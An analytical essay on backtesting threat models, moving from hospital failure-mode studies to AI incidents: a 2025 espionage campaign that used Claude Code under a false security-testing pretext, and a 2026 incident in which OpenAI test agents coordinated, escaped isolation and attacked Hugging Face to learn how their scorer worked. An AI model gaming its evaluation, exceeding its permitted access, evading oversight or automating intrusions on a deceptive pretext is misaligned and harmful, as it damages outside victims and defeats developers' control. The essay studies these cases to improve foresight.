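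Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that the team had mostly discussed wrong actions and neglected delays and omissions. The same explanation would fit the omitted antibiotic doses. FMEA may encourage this oversight because participants must score the severity of each failure, and a delay often has no measurable effect on treatment. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest asking, for each step, what ensures that somebody performs it, although neither study tested whether this would have helped. The guideword "no" in a hazard and operability study prompts much the same question.

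The paper doesn't give the date of the analysis, so readers can't tell which incidents came before it. Gilmore also matched the incidents to the list he had drafted, and the paper reports no second coder. Some of his decisions were strict. He counted the software fault as a miss, although it had produced a plan that the machine couldn't deliver and the list included a planner doing the same. He also counted the two missing scans as misses; the list included errors in imaging, but not a failure to take the images. A more lenient judge could have accepted all three, which would have raised the hit rate to 74%.

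He may have credited other entries with too many incidents. He attributed eight incidents to two entries about the decision to treat, an unsuitable patient and a poor choice of dose. But the paper describes only seven at that step, and five of those were failures to complete a form correctly.

Gilmore and Rowbottom compare their result with one from *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015). Yang and colleagues listed 63 possible failures in planning a high-precision form of radiotherapy and checked the list against 33 near misses already in their department's records. The list covered 20 of the near misses (61%) and missed 13.

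Yang and colleagues report that the analysis missed 17% of failures. They divided the 13 failures it missed by 76, which is those 13 plus the 63 it listed. The department had no record of most of those 76 ever happening, so a team can lower this percentage just by listing more failures. If the analysis had listed 250 failures and missed the same 13 incidents, the figure would have been 5%.

Yang and colleagues also found that the missed incidents were less severe than the failures on the list, but this depends partly on whose severity ratings are used. An earlier conference abstract on the same comparison, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), notes that three of the 13 missed incidents were rated severe or critical in the department's incident system.

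### A failure list on the reporting screen

*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of the four studies in which the incidents clearly came after the analysis. A German radiotherapy department put its failure list into its incident-reporting software. Staff reporting an incident saw buttons for the known failures at their step of the process, drawn from a list of 23, and pressed the one that matched or opened a new issue. A safety officer then checked the new issues, linked some to existing entries and worked out which failures could have led to the rest.

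Over 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, and 133 were relevant to the analysis. The original list covered 91 of these (68%), and the other 42 led the department to add 16 failures to the list.

Most of the hits came from one failure, in which the outline of an organ the radiation should spare was missing, mislabelled or badly drawn. Staff reported this 68 times. Without those reports, the hit rate would have been 23 of 65, or 35%. The list covered 17 of the 31 relevant near misses, but 14 of those it covered were problems with organ outlines. Excluding these 14, it covered only 3 of the remaining 17.

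Counting kinds of failure instead of reports also gives a lower figure. Eleven of the original 23 failures occurred during the study, along with the 16 that the department added, so the original list contained about 41% of the kinds that occurred. The hit rate based on reports is useful to a manager who wants to prevent as many incidents as possible, but the count of kinds is better for judging a gap-finding method, because a second report of the same failure doesn't test whether the method can find anything else.

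The missing failures weren't trivial. In one, a clerk mistypes a birthday, can't find the patient's record and creates a second one, so that the department may overlook radiation the patient has already received. Staff reported this seven times, and it got the highest risk score of the 16 additions. Overall, the additions scored no lower for risk than the original failures. This differs from the result of Yang and colleagues, perhaps because the German department had set aside reports with negligible effects before looking for new failures. (Kornek and colleagues also cite Yang's analysis as having identified 13 of 33 near misses, but 13 is the number it missed.)

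Because staff could report incidents by pressing buttons for the listed failures, this test is less independent than it appears from the dates. Staff may have noticed and reported listed failures more readily, or pressed the button for the closest match when an incident didn't quite fit. Sometimes staff who saw too many buttons skipped them and opened a new issue, which created a bias in the other direction. Adding failures to the list after each incident is good safety practice, but the updated list can't be scored against the incidents used to update it.

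### What a few dozen incidents can settle

The intervals below show the range of underlying hit rates that are reasonably compatible with each count.

| Study | Incidents covered | Hit rate | 95% confidence interval | Incidents relative to the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 13 of 22 | 59% | 39–77% | Before |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 of 33 | 61% | 44–75% | Before |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 25 of 38 | 66% | 50–79% | Not stated |
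| Kornek and colleagues | 91 of 133 | 68% | Omitted, because half the reports concern one failure | After |

The lung team's hit rate was about seven percentage points higher than the antibiotic teams'. With so few incidents, the true difference could be anything from about 17 points in the antibiotic teams' favour to 31 points in the lung team's. Researchers would need roughly 820 incidents for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of seven points. At 38 incidents every two years, the lung service would take about 43 years to collect that many.

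Even these intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every incident as independent. If one faulty routine caused several of the omitted doses, the 22 antibiotic incidents contain less information than 22 unrelated ones would.

Checking two methods against the same incidents is more efficient, since only the incidents that one method covers and the other misses can separate them. But a small sample can still mislead. Suppose one method covers 13 of 22 incidents and another covers 17, with 12 in common. The second method covers five incidents that the first misses, and the first covers one that the second misses. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so the lead of 18 percentage points could easily be luck.

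### Incident records as an imperfect standard

More incidents would narrow the intervals but wouldn't correct bias in the record. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems detected about 6% of the adverse events that a systematic review of patients' records found. In another study they cite, spontaneous reports identified 1% of prescribing errors.

People don't report errors at random, so reported errors can give a misleading hit rate, whereas a small random sample would still give a fair one. In the lung study, physicists and radiographers submitted all 38 reports and doctors submitted none. Suppose a hospital's staff make 100 errors by doing something wrong and report 20% of them, and make 300 errors by leaving something undone and report 2% of them. The record then contains 20 wrong actions and 6 omissions. A list that covers every wrong action but no omissions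 would have a hit rate of 77%, although it covers only 25% of the errors.

A list of predicted hazards may also differ from an incident record because the record is flawed. *Integration of prospective and retrospective methods for risk analysis in hospitals* (Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2009) compared hazard analyses with incident reports for two units of a Dutch hospital. The two sources differed on which risks existed and how large they were. The researchers concluded that one or both sources were biased, and recommended combining them.

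A hazard analysis can change which incidents staff later report. In *Prospective risk analysis prior to retrospective incident reporting and analysis* (Kessels-Habraken, De Jonge and colleagues, 2010), six wards in one hospital did a hazard analysis before introducing a new reporting system, while six in another hospital did them in the opposite order. The wards that analysed hazards first reported a wider range of incidents, and doctors submitted a larger share of the reports. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so the order isn't certain to be the cause. If it is, incidents recorded after a hazard analysis aren't an independent test of it, because the analysis influenced what people noticed and reported.

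### What carries over to AI

The hospital studies tested how well people could foresee failures in ordinary clinical work. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) is closer to AI threat modelling because the team used four language models to look for failures in automatic radiotherapy planning software. The models proposed 190 failures. After removing duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, the team kept 79 that earlier analyses of the software had not listed.

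The team and two groups of users in South Africa judged several of the new failures plausible, but nobody compared them with recorded incidents. The new failure with the highest risk score, a user skipping a quality check, is close to an earlier entry about necessary checks not being performed. Nair and colleagues argue that the earlier failure came from excessive trust in automation, while the new one came from confusion over whose job the check was. An incident record containing cases that the old list had missed would let the team count how many of those cases the 79 additions covered.

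In medicine, failure analyses are still rarely checked against recorded incidents. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports 59 possible failures in eight processes at a Finnish children's department. The department had an incident-reporting system, but the study did not compare the possible failures with the incidents recorded there.

Reporting bias would affect AI incident records too. If the invoicing agent fails to pay a supplier, the supplier will complain. But if it enters a false delivery confirmation and pays for goods that never came, the supplier has no reason to object and the company's own records look normal. A hit rate based on complaints would therefore favour a threat model that focused on late payments.

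AI threat modellers may also overlook omissions, because it is easier to imagine an agent doing something alarming than failing to act. A team concerned with catastrophic harm can reasonably ignore most delays and missed appointments, but not omissions that disable safeguards against something worse, such as an agent failing to pass a suspicious invoice to a person or an employee never reading the monitoring alerts.

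The hospital evidence is weakest for severe harm. The lung incidents harmed no patients, and the antibiotic incidents that could be compared with the teams' ratings caused minor harm at most. A team could foresee incidents like these well and severe ones badly, or the reverse. AI developers have the same difficulty, because the pathways they most want to foresee have the fewest recorded cases.

Past hit rates predict future ones less well when adversaries are involved. Checking for drugs given by the wrong route doesn't make omitted doses more common in a hospital, but a fraudster who finds one method blocked will look for another. Suppose a threat model lists six of the ten ways to defraud a company, and the company blocks all six. Every successful fraud the next year will use one of the other four, so the hit rate will be zero even though the threat model prevented many losses.

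Shebl and colleagues warn that FMEA results are valid only for a limited time, because guidelines change, doctors rotate and hospitals adopt new electronic systems. One of the German department's 16 additions concerned a deep-learning model, used for research, that could mark a bleed as a tumour. If an upgrade to an AI product opens a new pathway after the threat analysis, the analysis may have missed it only because it was out of date. To tell this apart from a failure of the method, the company would have to record the system's version and permissions with every incident and check whether the pathway existed at the time of the analysis.

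## Whether threat models written before 2025 anticipated the AI-orchestrated espionage campaign

A hospital department can check its failure list against dozens of similar incidents, but there are far fewer cases for checking old forecasts of AI-assisted hacking. One of the most disputed became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that spies had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a hacking campaign. Researchers had been warning about automated hacking since at least 2018. Whether they anticipated this campaign depends on which parts of it count and how much of Anthropic's account one believes.

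### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group breached a handful of them.

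The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. People chose the targets, and a framework the group had built then split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for real security companies and to be testing their clients' defences. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs that security testers use, and the group's own code mainly connected them to Claude.

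Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Human operators approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of which data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

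This account gives six elements to look for in older documents: a state actor, a commercial coding agent, a deceptive pretext, automation across the whole intrusion, parallel targets, and human approval points. They describe the access and the steps in more detail than the usual elements of a harm pathway do, because people argue about those two parts. The harm was stolen information, which is not a new outcome of espionage.

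### What the 80–90% measures

Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the effort, but it doesn't define the unit of effort. In one of the two examples it gives timings for, Claude spent 1–4 hours finding a weakness and getting in, while the operator spent 2–10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent 2–6 hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent 5–20 minutes. People's share of the time in these examples was between about 1% and 14%, so the overall estimate probably counts something other than time or includes other work.

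Neither measure seems to include building the framework. The CyberScoop article *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said this was the hardest part of the system and that people did it. If, for example, the group spent 300 hours building the framework and the attacks took another 300 hours, with Claude doing 270 of those, Claude would have done 90% of the work on the attacks but 45% of the work on the whole project.

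Klein also said that after Claude had listed a target's systems, it waited for a person to review the list before testing the systems. He called the operation "the most autonomous misuse we've seen" but said it was not fully automatic. He thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a figure in its shorter post, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak. The corrected version says thousands of requests, often several per second. The error matters because Anthropic treats the operation's speed as proof that the model was working by itself. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, but an ordinary network scanner can match it.

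### Doubts about the evidence and the novelty

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that defenders can search for in their systems. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. This may have helped those organisations, but it doesn't let anyone else check the account.

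Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, compared with standard tools, and how often people had to step in. The answers would also show how large a change there was for forecasters to foresee.

Other critics were blunter. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". It also quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why models would give attackers 90% of what they want when other users get flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Even if he was right about their motives, that wouldn't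 make the report false.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes several academics who accepted the outline of Anthropic's account but disputed the degree of autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen saw "a hybrid model" of people and AI, and thought that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the attacks trivial and said that what was new was how far the AI had directed them. The press release asking Anthropic to testify, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), has "Partially Autonomous" in its title, a weaker description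 than the company's own "largely autonomously".

The attribution to China also rests mostly on Anthropic's word. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared not to work on one Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

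Most of these doubts concern how much Claude did and how new that was. Apart from those who dismissed the whole report, the critics did not dispute that the group used a commercial coding agent, lied to it about the purpose of the work, or attacked many targets at once. They also agreed that people made the important decisions, and thought Anthropic had given this too little weight. A backtest can therefore treat these four elements as fairly well established, the state actor as probable, and the extent of automation as disputed.

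### What later reports add

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's way of working has "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware when they had. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

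These cases make it less likely that the 2025 campaign was a fluke or an exaggeration. However, they also come from Anthropic, which selected its most notable and novel investigations, so they can't show how common such operations are. Microsoft had already described the Russian group's malware delivery method in July 2026, which provides some outside support. This time Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for several groups, which addresses the kind of complaint Beaumont made but can't settle what GTG-1002 did.

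In Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts, 80% of the account holders misused Claude Code between March 2025 and March 2026, so GTG-1002's use of a coding agent was normal. Its use of AI in the later stages of an attack was unusual, since only 54 of the account holders (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network.

### What ATT&CK can and cannot record

MITRE ATT&CK's entry for the campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Almost all fall under long-established tactics: reconnaissance, preparing resources, gaining and keeping access, stealing credentials, exploring the network, and collecting and removing data. Only two directly concern AI, one for obtaining it and one for generating content with it. Some of the campaign's most distinctive features appear only in the text accompanying the techniques.

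| Element | Where it appears in MITRE's entry |
|---|---|
| State actor | In the summary, as a "likely China nexus espionage actor" |
| Commercial coding agent | In a sub-technique for obtaining AI |
| Deceptive pretext | In the summary |
| Automation across the intrusion | In the summary; the techniques list the steps separately, with nothing to connect them |
| Parallel targets | In the summary, as approximately 30 entities |
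| Human approval points | In a remark under the technique for removing data |

A defender who searched ATT&CK for other campaigns with the same techniques would find many that didn't use AI, and would miss any later campaign that used the same kind of orchestration with different tools. The pretext fits better in ATLAS, because tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards is an attack on an AI system, but putting it there splits the campaign between two catalogues.

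At least one of MITRE's matches looks forced. MITRE listed the servers that connected Claude to its tools under a technique for compromising someone else's infrastructure, but Anthropic's report says only that the group used dedicated testing systems, not that it had hijacked them.

Anthropic's own mapping also differs from MITRE's. Guru and colleagues count 30 techniques, including two ways of moving between machines through remote services. MITRE's list has no lateral movement techniques, although MITRE's summary says that the group moved laterally. MITRE presumably worked from the public report, while Anthropic had its own records. Anyone who scores a forecast technique by technique will get different results from the two lists.

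### Scoring a forecast from 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the kind of report people have in mind when they say that experts predicted the campaign. It grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. Two of its 26 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped to found Anthropic. The report appeared more than seven years before the campaign, so it could not have drawn on knowledge of it, and it describes attacks in enough detail to compare them with a real one.

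The table scores the document's general framework, scenarios and analysis of digital security. As in the comparison of harm pathways with a baseline list, each element is named, covered only in broader terms, or absent. As a partial control for hindsight bias, the last column scores the same document against an alternative that Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop. She said she would have built something in-house, and was surprised that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, which was likely to expose it. She thought the group might have wanted publicity.

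| Element | Nearest words in the 2018 report | The 2025 campaign | The same campaign with an in-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State actor | "cybercriminals and state actors" | Named | Named |
| AI system | "Commercial systems are used in harmful and unintended ways" | Broader terms | Named, in another passage |
| Deceptive pretext | None | Absent | Not needed |
| Automation across the intrusion | "various tasks that make up their attack pipeline" | Broader terms | Broader terms |
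| Parallel targets | "larger-scale and more numerous attacks" | Named | Named |
| Human approval points | "autonomously or in concert with humans" | Broader terms | Broader terms |

Brundage and colleagues clearly anticipated two elements of the campaign. They expected states to use AI for hacking, and they explained that it would let the same group attack more targets because attackers can copy software that does the work of skilled people.

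It is harder to say whether the paper anticipated the misuse of a commercial coding agent. Its examples of misused commercial systems are drones and self-driving vehicles that carry explosives or cause crashes. It also notes that criminals might be tempted to build on large AI models that big companies keep in the cloud. That comes close to what GTG-1002 did, but the passage is about physical attacks and refers to image classifiers and similar systems. The paper describes in-house models much more directly. Researchers had already trained programs that altered malware until antivirus software no longer recognised it, and the paper's authors expected states and criminals to make "similar efforts".

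On automation, the paper lists many separate uses of AI, including finding vulnerabilities, writing exploit code, choosing targets and avoiding detection. It does not describe one system that does everything from the first scan to sorting the stolen data. A lenient judge might count the list as a description of such a system, but the paper's examples for the attack pipeline are payment processing and conversations with ransomware victims, which come at the end of a crime.

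People also have a different role in one scenario written before 2025. An AI system studies a robot administrator's online profile and works out that she would open a brochure about model trains. A human freelancer then writes the malicious code. In the 2025 campaign, Claude wrote the code and people gave permission to use it.

The pretext is missing because the authors treated deception of AI systems as something attackers do to other people's systems, for example by changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign. GTG-1002 instead had to deceive the system it was using, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who trains his own model doesn't have this problem. A very generous judge could count the pretext under the authors' warning that AI systems have new kinds of vulnerability, but that warning would cover almost any way of misleading a computer.

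By these criteria, the 2018 report fits the in-house alternative slightly better than the actual campaign. The alternative is an imperfect control, because a state could have run an in-house campaign in secret. Still, the report gave readers in 2018 no reason to expect the version that became public over the in-house one. On the four-step anticipation scale used for backtests, the report reaches the mechanism step, because it describes AI removing the shortage of skilled labour that limits attackers. A coder who counts how the group got its AI as part of the mechanism would credit the report only with anticipating the general category.

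The report doesn't reach the next step, which requires stating conditions or timing. It covers technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023, two years and seven months before the campaign. Its only condition for attacks by states was that capable AI techniques would become "more widely distributed". GTG-1002 never possessed the model, so this condition fits only if access to a commercial service counts as distribution.

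It is also hard to show that the report led to a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues noted that cloud companies could enforce rules against malicious use if they could identify it, which is roughly how Anthropic stopped the campaign. They also discussed controlling access to AI through central services. But a company that sells access to a model has its own reasons to watch for abuse, and two shared authors don't prove that Anthropic's monitoring came from the report.

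### Forecasts that have not come true

No known attack resembles the report's most detailed cyberattack scenario, in which crime groups in eastern Europe use neural networks to find new software flaws and release ransomware called WannaLaugh. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each, for a total of several billion euros. The same is true of a scenario in which assassins hide a bomb in a cleaning robot, which recognises a finance minister and drives towards her.

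Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were illustrations, not definitive forecasts, and that some might never happen. This is a good reason not to count WannaLaugh as a failed prediction. But the bullet points about automated hacking come from the same chapter and carry the same disclaimer, so a scorer who excuses WannaLaugh for that reason can't count them as successful predictions.

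*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that attacks using machine learning would appear soon, if they hadn't already, and cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected AI-assisted attacks within 12 months. Nobody can say whether those respondents were right because, as the paper noted, it is difficult to tell from the outside whether an attacker used AI, human labour or simple automation. According to Klein, the attackers whom Anthropic was watching in March 2025 were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. Six months later, GTG-1002 was running its framework. A forecast of steady progress would have overestimated attackers' use of AI for most of the period and underestimated how fast it changed at the end.

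They also expected AI to make attacks harder to trace. In this case AI made the attack easier to trace, at least for Anthropic, because the group used a service whose logs showed when the operators stopped work for the day. Later attackers may be harder to identify. Several groups in the September 2026 report used stolen access keys, which made their activity look like that of the keys' legitimate owners. Anthropic also says the sophistication of an operation is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

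Other parts of the report anticipated later incidents very well. The report pointed out that an attacker could have AI produce many variants of the same malware and use the verdicts of security tools to choose among them. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's 2026 report ran a loop of this kind. The earlier report also suggested that AI might eventually impersonate someone in a video chat, as happened in the Arup fraud. It would look much more accurate if scored against either of these incidents than it does for the 2025 campaign.

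### The case for foresight in kind

Defenders of the 2018 report can say that it identified the right cause. The report called cybersecurity "largely labor-constrained" and argued that AI would let attackers do more with the same skill and resources. Klein's estimate that the campaign replaced about ten people describes this effect. The report also expected more kinds of people to become capable attackers, and the undergraduates and the lone activist in the 2026 report fit that expectation. A government that took the argument seriously in 2018 could have started preparing for cheaper and more numerous attacks without knowing which product the attackers would use.

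This argument rests on the state actor, the automation and the parallel targets, and it is a good one for anyone who sets budgets or decides how many defenders to train. But all three elements have the same marks in the last two columns of the table. They show that the authors understood the general direction, and would have shown the same if a different campaign had happened instead.

### The case that the route was missed

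Someone deciding which tests to run needs to know how the attack would work. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and neural networks that look for flaws in software. They also expected text-writing programs to help with phishing, spam and propaganda. A tester who relied on the report would have measured how well AI finds vulnerabilities and disguises malware. Nothing in the report would have led the tester to tell a coding assistant a false story about a security contract and see how much of an intrusion it would carry out.

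Anthropic's statements support the point about timing. The company wrote that it had expected these capabilities to keep improving, but that the speed of improvement "at scale" stood out. It also said the attack depended on features that were absent or much less developed a year earlier, including models' ability to work in a loop with little supervision and their access to software tools.

The elements behind this case are the commercial coding agent, the pretext, the approval points and the extent of the automation. The 2018 threat model had a gap, and an organisation still using its list in 2025 would have been unprepared for the pretext. The omission was reasonable at the time, because nobody in 2018 could have been expected to describe a product that was seven years away.

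### The case that the campaign was too ordinary to test anyone

A backtest needs an event that a forecaster could have failed to foresee. If the campaign was ordinary automation with a language model attached, almost any warning about automated hacking would match it. The approval points, the open-source tools and MITRE's list of mostly familiar techniques support that description of the campaign, as do earlier examples of automation. In 2016, programs attacked one another without human help in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Another example is Hexstrike, a package that heise describes as letting AI agents operate more than 150 security tools.

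Representative Andy Ogles described this kind of activity as though it were routine when Anthropic testified in December 2025. He spoke of China using automated tools to scan networks, manage stolen credentials and analyse data "across many targets simultaneously", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). That is a fair summary of GTG-1002, except that it leaves out the AI model. But he spoke a month after Anthropic's report, which may have influenced his description.

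How much these examples count against a forecast depends on when it was written. A document from the summer of 2025 would deserve little credit for describing what researchers had just demonstrated. The 2018 authors judged that such systems would improve rapidly, even though the best evidence then was a contest whose winning program had done badly against human experts. The campaign can therefore test their foresight even if specialists found it unremarkable by the time it happened.

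The case about the route holds up best of the three because it doesn't depend on the disputed percentage of tactical work that Claude did. If Claude did only half of that work, the campaign looks more ordinary, and having predicted this kind of attack is less impressive. But the group would still have used a commercial coding agent and lied to it, and the 2018 report doesn't mention that pretext.

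### What a published document can show about a method

None of this measures how well a gap-finding method works. The 2018 report contains what its authors decided to publish after a workshop and further research, and not every participant endorsed all of it. Somebody at the workshop may have proposed a pathway much closer to the 2025 campaign, which the authors then dropped as too speculative. The authors also didn't claim to have foreseen every malicious use, and said people would undoubtedly invent others.

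The same people might have done better or worse with a structured method. In a guideword workshop, a facilitator could apply "other than" to the statement that a user is who he claims to be, and someone would probably suggest the false security contract within minutes. But the facilitator would need a diagram in which a user makes claims to a model and the model decides whether to help, and few people would have drawn one in 2017.

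By 2024 the inference would have been obvious. Companies were selling coding assistants, and users had spent well over a year tricking chatbots with invented roles. A threat model from that year that left out deceptive pretexts would have missed something easy to observe. The 2018 report's scores therefore can't be applied to the policies that AI developers wrote in 2023 and 2024. Those policies should be scored separately, element by element, and held to a higher standard.

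## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it, so unlike the 2025 espionage campaign, the incident had no outside attacker for a threat modeller to imagine. It is a fairer test of foresight than an incident that happened seven years after the forecast, because the leading developers had all published or revised their safety policies since early 2025.

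### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it switched off some safeguards during the test to measure what the models could really do. It meant to keep the agents off the public internet and away from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

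The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

### What the agents wanted

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers before the attack began, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer and fail any agent that had cheated. In July, Fortune (2026) reported instead that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

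The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version made no such check. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

METR's evidence on motive comes partly from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough, because METR had AI agents classify the motives and had no time to check the results in detail. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their work but found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing.

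The agents' motive affects what a threat modeller would have needed to foresee. A company that expected agents to steal answers would have protected the answers, but that wouldn't have stopped agents that already had them. Predicting this attack in detail would have meant predicting that the agents would hold a false belief about the scorer.

### Scoring the developers' frameworks

A backtest can divide the incident into five elements: the harm came from a test, the victim was an outside company, the agents coordinated, their goal was to learn how the test was scored, and the developer noticed late. The table compares these with the risk categories in three developers' policies. Detailed definitions and internal documents may cover more than the categories do, but it is reasonable to score the categories because they guide which tests a company builds.

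OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three main categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds five research categories, including long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, current at the time of the attack, covered misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment. Anthropic's column is based on its 2025 policy, as summarised in *We read every lab’s safety plan so you don’t have to* (2025). Anthropic had revised that policy by 2026, so the column doesn't show what the company expected when the attack happened.

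| Element | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test is the source of the harm | No category | No category | No category |
| An outside company is the victim | Broader terms: cybersecurity | Broader terms: cyber misuse | Broader terms: cyber operations |
| Agents coordinate with one another | No category | No category | No category |
| Agents want to know how they are scored | Broader terms at best: sandbagging | Broader terms at best: misalignment | No category |
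| The developer notices late | Broader terms: undermining safeguards | Broader terms: undermining human control | No category |

The two matches for scoring are generous. Sandbagging involves a model reasoning about a test, but to lower its score, not to raise it as these agents were trying to do. Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment started from deceptive alignment, which it defined as "the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The agents got round human controls, but they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

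The matches for late detection are also weak. A model that undermines safeguards can delay its own discovery, but OpenAI's detection was slow partly because its monitors weren't running on these tests and because staff didn't pass on early warnings. A framework organised around what models can do has no obvious place for a developer's lapses.

On the anticipation scale used for backtests, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks reach the category step. Their categories cover the possibility that a model might act against its developer's wishes, but don't describe how a test could lead to an attack on another company.

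For comparison, suppose criminals had used a commercial model to break into Hugging Face. All three policies have a cyber category that fits this hypothetical attack well, so they gave readers more reason to expect it than the actual attack by agents under test.

A framework for severe harm should include the pathway behind this attack if the same pathway can lead to severe harm. A defender of the frameworks could fairly explain the missing categories by saying that the developers deliberately left out incidents like this one, which did limited damage. But OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that its models now make loss of control possible.

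### Known separately, missed together

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Somebody already knew about each of these. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and METR gives their estimate as 30–40%. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. One of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May.

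The impossible tasks mattered a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Anyone who had considered the agents' persistence, the unsolvable tasks and the message board together could have asked what the agents would do. An "unexpected confluence" of known facts counts as a recombination under the graded test for harm pathways.

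The word "rare" is more doubtful. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anthropic has also reported agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

How new the pathway was depends on the date of the baseline list and on whose knowledge it includes.

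| Baseline | What it contains | Grade of the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| The three policies' categories in 2025 | Cyberattacks and, at two developers, misaligned models | New element: no category covers a test as the source of harm or agents that coordinate |
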